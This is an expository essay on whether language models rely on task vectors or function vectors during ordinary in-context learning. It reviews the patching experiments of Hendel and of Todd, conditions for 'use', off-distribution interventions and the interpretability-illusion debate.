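# Whether language models use task vectors during ordinary in-context learning

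## In-context learning, patching and the two kinds of task vector

In-context learning is a language model's ability to carry out a task that it infers from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given the text

> hot → cold, big → small, clean →

a capable model continues with "dirty". Nothing in the prompt names the task. The two finished pairs, or demonstrations, show it, and the model applies it to the last input, the query. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, treat this as the standard meaning of the term. They set it apart from another quantity that has gone under the same name, the drop in a model's prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text.

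In 2023 two groups of researchers reported that a single vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, could replace the demonstrations. They took the vector from a model's computation on prompts like this one, inserted it while the model processed "clean →" by itself, and got antonyms. This does not settle whether models use task vectors during ordinary in-context learning, because the insertion would work in both of these cases. The model may ordinarily condense the demonstrations into such a vector and then compute the answer from it. Or, in an unpatched run, where nobody alters an internal value, it may produce "dirty" another way, for example by retrieving information from the demonstrations afresh in many layers.

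### What happens at the last arrow

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back, so the vector at each position is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that is used throughout this research, has 28 layers and vectors with 4,096 entries.

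A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from the streams at those positions, and adds the result to the current position's stream. One set of learned parameters determines how much weight each position gets, and another determines what the head copies. The MLP applies the same nonlinear transformation to each position separately. Since only the heads move information between positions, whatever the final arrow's stream contains about "hot → cold" must have come through attention.

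At the last token of the prompt, one layer's work comes to a single line:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_ℓj

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, m_ℓ is the output of that layer's MLP, and a_ℓj is the output of its j-th attention head. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that each component applies to the stream before using it as input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also leave it out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, arguing that for a fixed input it is close to a linear adjustment that neighbouring weights can absorb. This simplification is harmless when describing an unpatched run, but less so when someone adds a very long vector to the stream, because the rescaling then shrinks everything else there.

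The model predicts the next token from the last token's stream alone. A final matrix converts that stream into one score per vocabulary item, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. In the antonym prompt, the last token is the third arrow, so by the final layer the stream there must contain whatever makes "dirty" more probable than other tokens. The stream at this position, at any layer, is called the last-position state. In the middle layers, it might contain the task, some trace of "clean", an early estimate of the answer, the fact that the text is a list of pairs, or a mixture of all these.

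Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so changing the last-position state does not change the states at "clean" or any other earlier token.

### Patching, by replacement and by addition

To find out what an internal state does, researchers alter it and watch the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers run the model on a source prompt and save its internal values. They then run it on a destination prompt, overwrite the value at one chosen place with the saved one, and compare the output with that of the unaltered destination run. With "The Louvre is in" as source and "The Colosseum is in" as destination, a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" indicates that the patched value carried the identity of the landmark, or something the model had derived from it. Researchers usually repeat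 the patch across layers, positions and pairs of prompts, according to *PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of the technique for non-experts.

What a patch can reveal depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if the source were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same procedure would locate the language of the prompt and not the landmark. In the antonym case, the zero-shot prompt, which contains the query and no demonstrations, is "clean →". It lacks the antonym rule, but it is also shorter than the full prompt, has no repeated format, and does not contain "cold" and "small" just before the query. A state copied from one run to the other can carry information about any of these differences.

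What a patch tests also depends on the direction of copying. Copying a value from a run that works into one that fails tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on the value that was overwritten. Neither result implies the other. Researchers who only want to remove a component's contribution can instead replace its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts (mean ablation). A patched value can affect every later layer, so an ordinary patch does not show which of them responded to it. Path patching narrows this down by letting the altered value reach only one chosen component.

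An experimenter can put a vector θ into the last-position state in two ways:

replacement: h_ℓ := θ

addition: h_ℓ := h_ℓ + θ

Replacement discards everything the destination run had accumulated at that position. The model can still give an answer about "clean", because the word's position is intact and heads in later layers can read it from there. Addition combines the new vector with the old contents. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, suggest that this difference can change results in late layers, where a replacement overwrites what earlier layers have computed but an added vector cannot correct it.

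Addition also requires the experimenter to choose how much to scale the vector. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, for instance, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) multiply the vector by a scaling factor before adding it, and search for the combination of factor and layer that gives the highest accuracy. Replacing a state involves no scaling factor, since the state keeps the length it had in the source run.

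### The task vector: a copied state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, use replacement. Applied to the running example, their method starts by keeping the demonstrations and swapping the query for an arbitrary word of the same kind, a dummy query:

> hot → cold, big → small, tall →

They run the model on this prompt and save the state at the last arrow after layer L as the task vector, θ. They then run the model on "clean →" alone, replace the arrow's state after layer L with θ, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They choose the L that gives the best accuracy on a development set.

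This procedure rules out two shortcuts. In an ordinary run, the first L layers can attend to the query, so the state at the arrow might already contain information about "clean", or even the answer "dirty". Replacing the query with "tall" keeps both out of θ. (Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query, but dropped this because it performed poorly.) The later layers can ordinarily attend to the demonstrations, so the second run leaves them out. The tasks were 18 simple mappings with one-token answers, including antonyms, French to English, singular to plural, and country to capital.

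The procedure implements a general claim about in-context learning, which Hendel and colleagues write as

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

T is the transformer, S the set of demonstrations and x the query. A is a "learning algorithm" that computes θ from the demonstrations without using the query, and f applies the rule to x using θ, without direct access to S. They identify A with the first L layers at the arrow and f with the later layers. If the equation holds, the demonstrations affect the answer only through θ.

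A transformer could easily use a nearest-neighbour method instead. It might compare the query "clean" with "hot" and "big", find the closer match, and transform the query the way the prompt transforms that word. The information it took from the demonstrations would then depend on the query from the start, and there need not be a summary like θ.

The left side of the equation describes an unpatched run with all the demonstrations in place. The right side, as Hendel and colleagues implement it, describes a patched run without them. An experiment can check how often the two runs give the same answer. The paper goes further and states outright that the model reaches its answer in the unpatched run by the process the right side describes: "ICL functions by compressing a given training set into a single task vector". Its limitations section adds that it does not explain how the transformer forms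 or uses the vector.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) had already used the term "task vector" for a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. This vector is a direction in weight space, not a state that arises while the model processes a prompt, and the question about in-context learning does not concern it.

### The function vector: a sum of head outputs

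Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) worked on *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* at the same time as Hendel's group and began from a similar observation. They averaged the last-position state over many prompts for one task and added the average to a zero-shot run. Then they looked for something smaller than the full state that would better induce the model to perform the task. They searched only among attention heads, because these are the components that move information between positions.

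For each task t, Todd and colleagues first average each head's output at the last token over 100 prompts, each with ten demonstrations, that the model answers correctly. The mean, ā_ℓj, is the typical output of head j in layer ℓ for that task. Because the queries vary from prompt to prompt, averaging blurs whatever is specific to any one of them and keeps what the prompts have in common. That includes the task but also the layout, which marks inputs and outputs with "Q:" and "A:" where the running example has arrows.

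Next they score the heads on shuffled-label prompts, whose demonstrations have their outputs mixed up:

> hot → small, big → cold, clean →

The format and the vocabulary survive, but the pairs no longer show the rule, so the model is less likely to answer "dirty". While the model runs on such a prompt p̃, Todd and colleagues replace one head's output with its task average and measure how much the probability of the correct answer y rises. They call the rise the head's causal indirect effect:

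CIE(a_ℓj) = P(y | p̃, with a_ℓj := ā_ℓj) − P(y | p̃)

Suppose "dirty" has a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.14 after the average replaces one head's output, so that head's effect is 0.04. The head's final score is the mean of these effects over 25 shuffled prompts per task and all the tasks in the selection (18 for GPT-J). The score measures what a head's average output can restore when patched into a shuffled prompt, not how much an unpatched run depends on that head.

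The heads with the highest scores are the function-vector heads, or "FV heads" in Yin and Steinhardt's shorthand. Todd and colleagues take the top 10 in GPT-J, which has 448 heads in all, because for most tasks further heads added little. For larger models they raise the number roughly in proportion, to 100 of the 5,120 heads in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

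v_t = Σ ā_ℓj, over the selected heads

The selection is the same for every task, so the vectors for antonyms and for French translation differ only in the averages used to build them. Todd and colleagues apply a vector by adding it to the hidden state at the last position about a third of the way through the layers, after layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 in the large Llama model.

This last step differs from an unpatched run, where each head writes to the stream in its own layer and later heads work on a stream that earlier ones have already changed. The function vector adds all the heads' contributions at one layer. Todd and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the stream is additive, which gives nearby layers a common vector space.

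Many papers treat the two constructions as versions of one thing, and Yanaka and Yamamoto use "function vector" for both, but their contents differ. A task vector is everything that had accumulated at the arrow by layer L, including MLP outputs, the arrow's own embedding and any trace of the dummy query. The model reached that state in a run with a different query. A function vector leaves most of this out, but it is an average over a hundred prompts, so it may not occur in any single run. Wang and colleagues instead sum the outputs of the function-vector heads on one prompt, so the parts of their vector all occur in a single unpatched run.

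## What counts as a model using a task vector

The claim that models use task vectors rests on a short argument. Let v be either a copied last-position state or a sum of head outputs.

1. Inserting v into a run on "clean →" makes the model produce an antonym.
2. v came from runs in which the model produced antonyms from demonstrations.
3. Therefore the model uses v in those runs.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. Premise 1 is about a run without demonstrations in which an experimenter has set an internal value, while the conclusion is about runs with demonstrations and no such intervention. Also, "came from" in premise 2 can cover averaging, summing and rescaling, after which v may not match the state of any run.

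Early in their paper, Todd and colleagues report that adding the averaged antonym state at layer 12 of GPT-J gives the correct antonym in 24.3% of zero-shot runs. They write that this suggests the average encodes the antonym task. But a vector could encode the task well enough to make the model produce antonyms even if the model doesn't use that vector when it answers from demonstrations.

Showing that the demonstrations produce v and that v produces the answer does not guarantee that the demonstrations produce the answer through v. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the problem with an example from the philosophical literature. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have survived without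 it. The inference is safer when all influence has to pass through the middle link, and Mueller suggests that an entire residual stream could be such a bottleneck. The last-position state is a bottleneck only for information that has already reached that position, because heads in later layers can still fetch information directly from the demonstrations and bypass v.

### Four conditions

The premises that the argument lacks can serve as a definition. A model uses v to perform a task in context if v meets four conditions:

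- presence: v occurs in unpatched runs on the task;
- necessity: removing v from those runs makes the model worse at the task;
- correspondence: v has the claimed effect at the value it takes in those runs;
- normal readout: later layers respond to the inserted v by the route they ordinarily use.

Presence fails if no unpatched run contains anything close to v. An average can fail this condition even when it meets all the others. Suppose that two heads write to two coordinates, that later layers add the coordinates, and that antonym prompts produce either (2, 0) or (0, 2). The average is (1, 1). When inserted into a zero-shot run, it has the same effect as either real state, through the same weights and with a smaller norm, and disabling the two heads ruins the model's performance. But the model never computes (1, 1). It uses the total, 2, which it gets from either 2 + 0 or 0 + 2.

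If the model does just as well after the experimenter removes v from a run with demonstrations, v was not necessary. Even if v is present and can produce antonyms at its usual size and by its usual route, heads in later layers could determine the answer without it by comparing "clean" with "hot" and "big". Hendel and colleagues test something close to this. They leave demonstrations of one task in the prompt, patch in the vector of another, and find that the model mostly performs the vector's task. This shows that an inserted state can override the demonstrations, but not that the model would have failed without its own state.

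Removing a task vector is also an intervention, and a drop in performance may only reflect damage. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a value they never take, so even mean ablation puts them in an unnatural state.

Correspondence fails if v works only after the experimenter has changed it, most obviously by making it longer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports effective function vectors 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change in the two settings tested. A state can meet the other conditions and still fail this one. For example, a state that occurs in antonym runs might encode only that the answer should be an English adjective. The model would do worse without it, and later layers would use it in the ordinary way.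 But inserted at its natural value, it would make the model produce some adjective, not necessarily the antonym, so it would not carry the antonym rule as claimed.

Normal readout fails if v produces the right answer through components that don't produce it in unpatched runs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026), which builds detectors for such cases, identifies them by whether the model's decision depends on later computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output. A vector can meet the other three conditions and still fail this one, because later layers have different information available in the zero-shot run than in the run with demonstrations. For example, v might lead the model to answer "dirty" for "clean" in both runs, by directing later heads to the most useful pairs when the prompt contains demonstrations, and by causing an MLP to recall a stored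 opposite when it doesn't.

Philosophers of language models distinguish between containing information and using it in much the same way. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two criteria that Harding proposed in 2023: the system uses the information in its activations to perform the task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. The paper rejects the second as a requirement for representation, but for task vectors it suggests a test that needs no patching. If a model misrepresents an antonym task as a synonym task and answers with a synonym, such as "tidy", its state should resemble the states from synonym prompts.

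### A network with a dormant term

A network with two hidden values is enough to show how an insertion can succeed by a route that is silent in unpatched runs. Let its margin in favour of the correct answer be

margin = 4·h1 + 6·ReLU(h2 − 1)

ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so h2 has no effect until it exceeds 1. In unpatched runs h2 never exceeds 0.5, so the second term is a dormant pathway, one that contributes only when someone intervenes. Suppose a zero-shot run leaves the hidden values at (0, 0.1) and demonstrations shift them by v = (0.05, 0.2). An experimenter then adds multiples of v to the hidden values in the zero-shot run.

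| Added vector | Hidden values | From h1 | From the dormant term | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v | (0.05, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4v | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 10v | (0.5, 2.1) | 2.0 | 6.6 | 8.6 |

At its natural size, v affects the margin only through h1. Another term, which contributes nothing in any unpatched run, switches on at 4.5v. Each additional v raises the margin by 0.2 below that point and by 1.4 above it, so at 10v this term supplies 77% of the margin. An experimenter who searches for the most effective scaling factor will therefore choose one at which success is least informative about unpatched runs.

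The success of 10v is poor evidence for the argument's conclusion, although the conclusion is true in this network because the model does use the h1 part of v when demonstrations supply it. Suppose the demonstrations had instead shifted the hidden values by (0, 0.2). Adding ten times that vector would still give a margin of 6.6, but the model would not be using the vector, since deleting it from an unpatched run would change nothing. The success of the large vector is therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart.

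### States that unpatched runs do not reach

Interventions on real models often produce off-distribution states, which are internal states unlike those in unpatched runs. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common techniques: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features), and swapping values between runs within a learned subspace. For all three, the earth mover's distance between altered and natural states, which is roughly how far one cloud of points must move to coincide with the other, was larger than the distance between comparable sets of natural states. Adding a mean difference, the technique most like adding a function vector, produced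 states outside the natural range even though it controlled behaviour with high accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that the measurements show divergence and do not prove any method's conclusions wrong.

A patch can leave the natural range even if it only recombines values from natural states. Suppose that the natural states fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take a source state c + a and a target state c + b, both inside the disc, and build a patched state from the source's first coordinate and the target's second. Its distance from the centre is

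√(a1² + b2²)

If a = (r, 0) and b = (0, r), both states lie on the edge of the disc, but the patched state lies r√2 from the center, about 41% further out. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this problem. In such a box, every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others.

The same reasoning applies when the "coordinates" are whole token positions. Hendel and colleagues patch in a last-position state that the model computed, at its original length, so the state is natural by itself and the problem of scale doesn't arise. But it comes from a run with demonstrations, while the states at "clean" come from a run without them. The patched run is therefore still not natural, because no unpatched run contains that combination.

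An off-distribution state may be harmless. If a later layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and an edit adds a vector n for which Wn = 0, then

W(h + n) = Wh + Wn = Wh

and the layer's output stays the same. The vectors that W sends to zero make up its null space. Grant and colleagues extend the idea from one matrix to all later computation: an edit is behaviourally null if it leaves the output unchanged for every state under consideration. In the toy network, adding 4v pushes h2 to 0.9, well above its natural maximum of 0.5. Since the dormant term stays at zero, the change in h2 does no harm.

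Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or prepares a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. Their example is a network with three hidden ReLU units that sorts inputs into classes A and B. They take the difference between the average A state and the average B state and add it to the states of two kinds of B input. The network then classifies both kinds as A, but the decision for one kind comes from a unit that some A inputs ordinarily activate, while the decision for the other comes entirely from a unit that no natural input activates.

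The vector in this example has not been scaled up. Its length is 0.87, while every A state is at least 1 away from every B state. So a natural-scale edit, one no larger than the change that real inputs produce, can still fail the readout condition. Averaging causes a separate problem. The two A states score 0.25 and 0.5, but their average scores zero, which is too low to count as A. Function vectors are also averages, so they could have the same problem.

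Adding a context input and a third class, C, to the same network illustrates the delayed kind of harm. The edited state yields A when the context input is low but C when it exceeds 0.75, even though the context input alone would not produce C at values below 1. Testing only low values would miss this harm.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence matters depends on the claim it is meant to support. A null-space edit doesn't undermine a claim about a layer's total output, but it can invalidate one about the individual products of activations and weights inside the layer, since these may change in ways that cancel out. Similarly, the dormant term in the toy network doesn't matter to someone who only wants a vector that elicits antonyms, but the 6.6 points it contributes are an artefact if the claim is about how the model answers from demonstrations.

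### The dispute over an "interpretability illusion"

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already constructed a concrete case of this kind. They studied subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Their illustration is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

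h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The unit h1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The unit h2 could change the output but is zero for every input. Only h3 carries information from the input to the output. Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, although the patch did not change h3. The patch used the difference in h1 between the two runs to make h2 nonzero, which changed the output.

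Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that mention two people, say Mary and John, and then break off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". They used optimisation to find a direction in the MLP of layer 8 that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. They then removed the part of the direction that lay in the null space of the MLP's output matrix. That part cannot affect the MLP's output on its own, yet removing it cut the effect to 13.5%. Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. They also found such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

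Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their main objection is that good explanations also fail the null-space test. In the three-unit network, h3 is the undisputed faithful direction, but it is not perpendicular to the null space of the output weights, because changes in h2 and h3 can cancel. Removing the null-space part of h3 leaves 20% of the effect, so patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. A network's natural activations generally vary along null directions too, so reliance on such directions does not by itself show that an explanation is wrong.

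Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from language models weak. The patch that reduced the preference by 46.7% changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction may not have captured anything general. Wu and colleagues still call the contribution extremely valuable.

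The reply shows that the null-space test does not work as a general detector. But a patch may still produce the right output by a route the model does not normally take, which is the possibility the test was meant to detect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, makes a similar point. A successful intervention does cause the new output, but it does not necessarily validate an account of how the unmodified model computes its output.

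The dispute also shows that what counts as the "normal route" depends on how the model is divided into parts. Makelov and colleagues concede that, after a rotation of the hidden layer, their illusory direction takes the role of the faithful one. They justify the original description for language models on the grounds that attention heads and MLPs have been observed to do different kinds of work. The readout condition needs the same assumption, so anyone who applies the condition should name the heads, MLPs or neurons that make up the route.

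The specific mechanism that Makelov and colleagues describe is less of a worry for task vectors. Hendel's group replaces an entire state rather than part of one. Both kinds of task vector also enter the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely because everything earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it. When they removed the part of their own residual-stream direction that the relevant later heads could not read, its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, where anything above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. But the failure in the toy network with the dormant term does not require a disconnected direction. A vector that is too long, or an average that matches no real state, can also activate a dormant pathway from the residual stream.

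### Three hard cases

If later layers read v but the model has a second route to the same answer, removing v might not change the answer even though v helped produce it. Mueller applies a standard example from philosophy to neural networks: Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. The bottle would still break without one of the rocks, yet it would be odd to say that neither throw mattered. The necessity condition should therefore allow the experimenter to remove the substitutes for v as well. If the model still succeeds when only v or only the second route is removed, but fails when both are, v counts as used.

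Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had shown this kind of simultaneous redundancy in large language models. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing one component causes a measurable loss. Researchers had, however, found backup heads, which take over only when the main heads are disabled. To avoid missing such components, Mueller recommends counting a component as a cause if either removing it harms the behaviour or injecting it produces the behaviour. This rule is reasonable for a search that aims to overlook nothing, but it is too generous as a criterion of use, because it would count h2 in the toy network as used merely because injecting it produces the behaviour.

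A model might also spread its representation of a task over several positions. For example, the states at the tokens "cold" and "small" might each hold part of the antonym rule, which later heads combine. Copying either state alone into a zero-shot run might then achieve nothing, while copying both restores performance on the task. The four conditions can therefore hold for the two states together but fail for each one alone. In that case the model uses an internal representation of the task but not a task vector, which has to be a single vector.

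The appendix of *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) describes extracting function vectors at other prompt tokens as well as the last, choosing the heads and insertion layer separately for each position. Effective vectors tended to appear only at the key colon tokens, which take the place of the arrows in the running example. This shows which states can induce a task on their own, but it does not rule out contributions from positions whose states work only in combination.

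Finally, v might activate the right circuit from a state the model does not normally enter. Suppose a later unit triggers the antonym computation whenever h1 + h2 exceeds 1. Suppose also that demonstrations raise h1 to 1.2, while an experimenter raises h2 to 1.2, which never happens in unpatched runs. The two runs are identical from that unit onwards, so an experimenter who checked only the later components would find them all working normally. But v fails the presence criterion because the model does not use it in unpatched runs, even though the circuit it activates is real.

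Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as something that triggers a procedure but does not carry it out. That description fits this case and genuine use equally well. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to check whether v is the state that triggers the circuit in runs with demonstrations.

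## What successful patching does and does not show

Hendel and colleagues tested their replacement procedure in seven open models: LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. For each of the 18 tasks, they compared a run with demonstrations, a run on the query alone, and a run on the query alone with the task vector replacing the last-position state. On average, the patched runs kept around 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with demonstrations. With the query alone, the models reached only 10–20%.

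Accuracy on the development set peaked at an intermediate patching layer, which was similar across models of different sizes and depths. This fits the task-vector account, because a state copied too early would not yet encode the rule from the demonstrations, and one copied too late would leave few layers to apply it. A late state may also already contain an answer to the dummy query, such as "short" for "tall".

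The averages cover very different cases, as a few rows from their full results show:

| Task and model | Query alone | Patched | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, LLaMA 13B | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| First item of a list, LLaMA 30B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| To lowercase, GPT-J | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| English to Spanish, Pythia 2.8B | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Next letter, Pythia 12B | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

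LLaMA 30B picks the first item of a list almost every time without demonstrations, so patching can barely improve its accuracy. In the smallest Pythia model, patching in the vector for Spanish recovers only about a quarter of the accuracy that demonstrations add.

The next-letter row raises a different problem, because the patched model does better than the ordinary one. Under the equation T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)), the two runs should give the same answer to every query, including the wrong answers. But if both scores come from the same queries, the patched run is right on at least a fifth of them where the ordinary run is wrong. Similar scores don't guarantee agreement either. The antonym scores of 0.74 and 0.80 would be possible even if both runs were right on only 54% of the queries. Hendel and colleagues report accuracy but not query-by-query agreement, so their results support the equation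 only loosely.

### The vector against the demonstrations

The patched prompts had no demonstrations, so these runs cannot show whether later layers reread demonstrations when the prompt contains them. Hendel and colleagues address this with their conflicting-task test, in which they keep demonstrations of task A in the prompt and patch in the vector for task B.

| Demonstrations (task A) | Inserted vector (task B) | Accuracy on A, unpatched | Accuracy on B, patched |
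|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

After demonstrations like "walk → walked", a model patched with the gerund vector usually continues "go →" with "going" and not "went". If the later layers inferred the task again from the demonstrations, the answer would be "went". This is the paper's best argument that the later layers don't reread the demonstrations, since the demonstrations are available to them and the model still mostly performs the other task. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the vector and largely disregards the demonstrations.

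That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because accuracy measures only which answer scores highest. Suppose the last-position state adds 3 points to the score of its task's answer, and rereading the demonstrations adds 2 to the score of theirs. In the conflicting run, "going" gets 3 points and "went" gets 2, so the model performs task B. In the unpatched run, both add to the score of "went", which gets 5 points, 40% of them from rereading. The test result would be the same if rereading contributed nothing. Two of the three vectors fail in 22–23% of cases, which could be a sign of such competition. Hendel and colleagues suggest that the remaining demonstrations may lower accuracy, but they don't report how many of the failures were answers to task A.

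Replacing the state may also stop later heads from rereading the demonstrations. A head's attention weights depend on the residual stream at the position where it writes, here the final arrow. In an ordinary run, that stream may contain enough information about "go" for a later head to find the most similar demonstration. The patch replaces this information with a state from a run with another query. A nearest-neighbour method could therefore work in every unpatched run and still fail in the patched one.

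*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a version of the test that avoids the first problem, using transformers trained on sequences with known transition probabilities. This version also inserts task information that conflicts with the rest of the sequence, but it compares the model's output with the full distribution over next states that a given source of task information implies. It could therefore detect a weak influence from the original sequence even when that influence doesn't change the most probable answer.

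Another approach leaves the state alone and cuts off access to the demonstrations. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces a mask that blocks all attention to the instructions and examples from a chosen layer onwards. If the model no longer translates when the mask starts at layer 20, for example, the later layers still needed information from the context. If it translates as well as before, they didn't need that information. Like patching, masking is an intervention, but it doesn't supply the model with a task from elsewhere.

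### Adding the function vector

Todd and colleagues average their main results over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, country to capital, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GPT-NeoX is an open model with 20 billion parameters.

| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
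| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. The shuffled-label scores are higher throughout but less surprising, because Todd and colleagues had used shuffled prompts to select the heads, while zero-shot prompts are a new context for the vector.

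They then tested the vector in prompts less like the ones it came from. In 20 other prompt layouts, with markers such as "Input:" and "Output:" in place of "Q:" and "A:", it raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, with large differences between layouts. They also inserted it into ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x within five tokens 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. The vector could also override the meaning of the sentence. With it, GPT-J completed "The word injure can be understood as a synonym for" with "heal".

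In these sentences, the researchers added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated, so the effect did not have to last from a single addition. The effect also varied by task and wording. With the prompt "When I think of x, I usually", the French vector succeeded in 19.0% of cases and the past-tense vector in 16.1%. In some sentences, the French vector made GPT-J continue in French after translating the word. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captured more than the one-word task in the demonstrations.

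### How each patched run differs from an unpatched one

Neither procedure reproduces what happens at the last arrow when a model answers from demonstrations, but they depart from it in different ways.

| | Copied state | Summed head outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Where the vector comes from | One run with a dummy query | Averages over 100 runs |
| What it contains | Everything at the last position | Outputs of a few heads from several layers |
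| How it enters | Replaces the state after one layer | Joins the state after one layer |
| What is foreign in the patched run | Traces of the dummy query; a context without demonstrations | A sum that need not occur in any run; outputs that arrive in the wrong layer |

The model did compute the copied state, but for a different query. In the equation, A(S) depends only on the demonstrations, but the copied vector also depends on the query "tall". Blocking attention to the query gave poor results, which suggests that the arrow's state forms properly only when the model can attend to some query there, though the block itself may have disrupted the model.

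An experiment in Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, gives an idea of how much the wrong query can matter. They copied the last-position state from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B into a prompt that had eight demonstrations of the same task but a different query. The demonstrations were in place and the inserted state came from the right kind of run. Accuracy nevertheless fell from just under 80% to 56.1% on average over seven datasets. By the middle layer, then, the state contained something that was specific to its query and that the model could not fully replace. (The middle layer need not be the best one for this patch, and an earlier one might have done less harm.)

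The same patch into a prompt without demonstrations gave 37.8%. The copied state came from the same kind of run in both cases, so the 18-point difference must come from the demonstrations in the receiving prompt. Later heads may attend to the demonstrations directly, or they may attend to the query word, whose state the demonstrations have already influenced. Either way, later layers probably don't get all their information about the task from the last-position state.

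Removing the demonstrations also changes how later heads attend to the query, because attention weights sum to one over the available positions. A head that attended equally to all positions would give "clean" 5% of its weight in a 20-token prompt but a third in a three-token prompt. A patched zero-shot run may therefore pass more information about "clean" to the arrow than an ordinary run does, which could make the readout easier.

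The function vector has no single dummy query and leaves the existing state in place, but adding it changes when the heads' outputs arrive and how they combine. GPT-J's ten selected heads include one in layer 8, one in layer 12 and one in layer 24, but the vector enters at layer 9. The layer 24 head's contribution therefore arrives 15 layers early, and every layer in between can respond to it. At layer 24, the head also writes whatever it computes from the zero-shot prompt, so the patched run contains both outputs.

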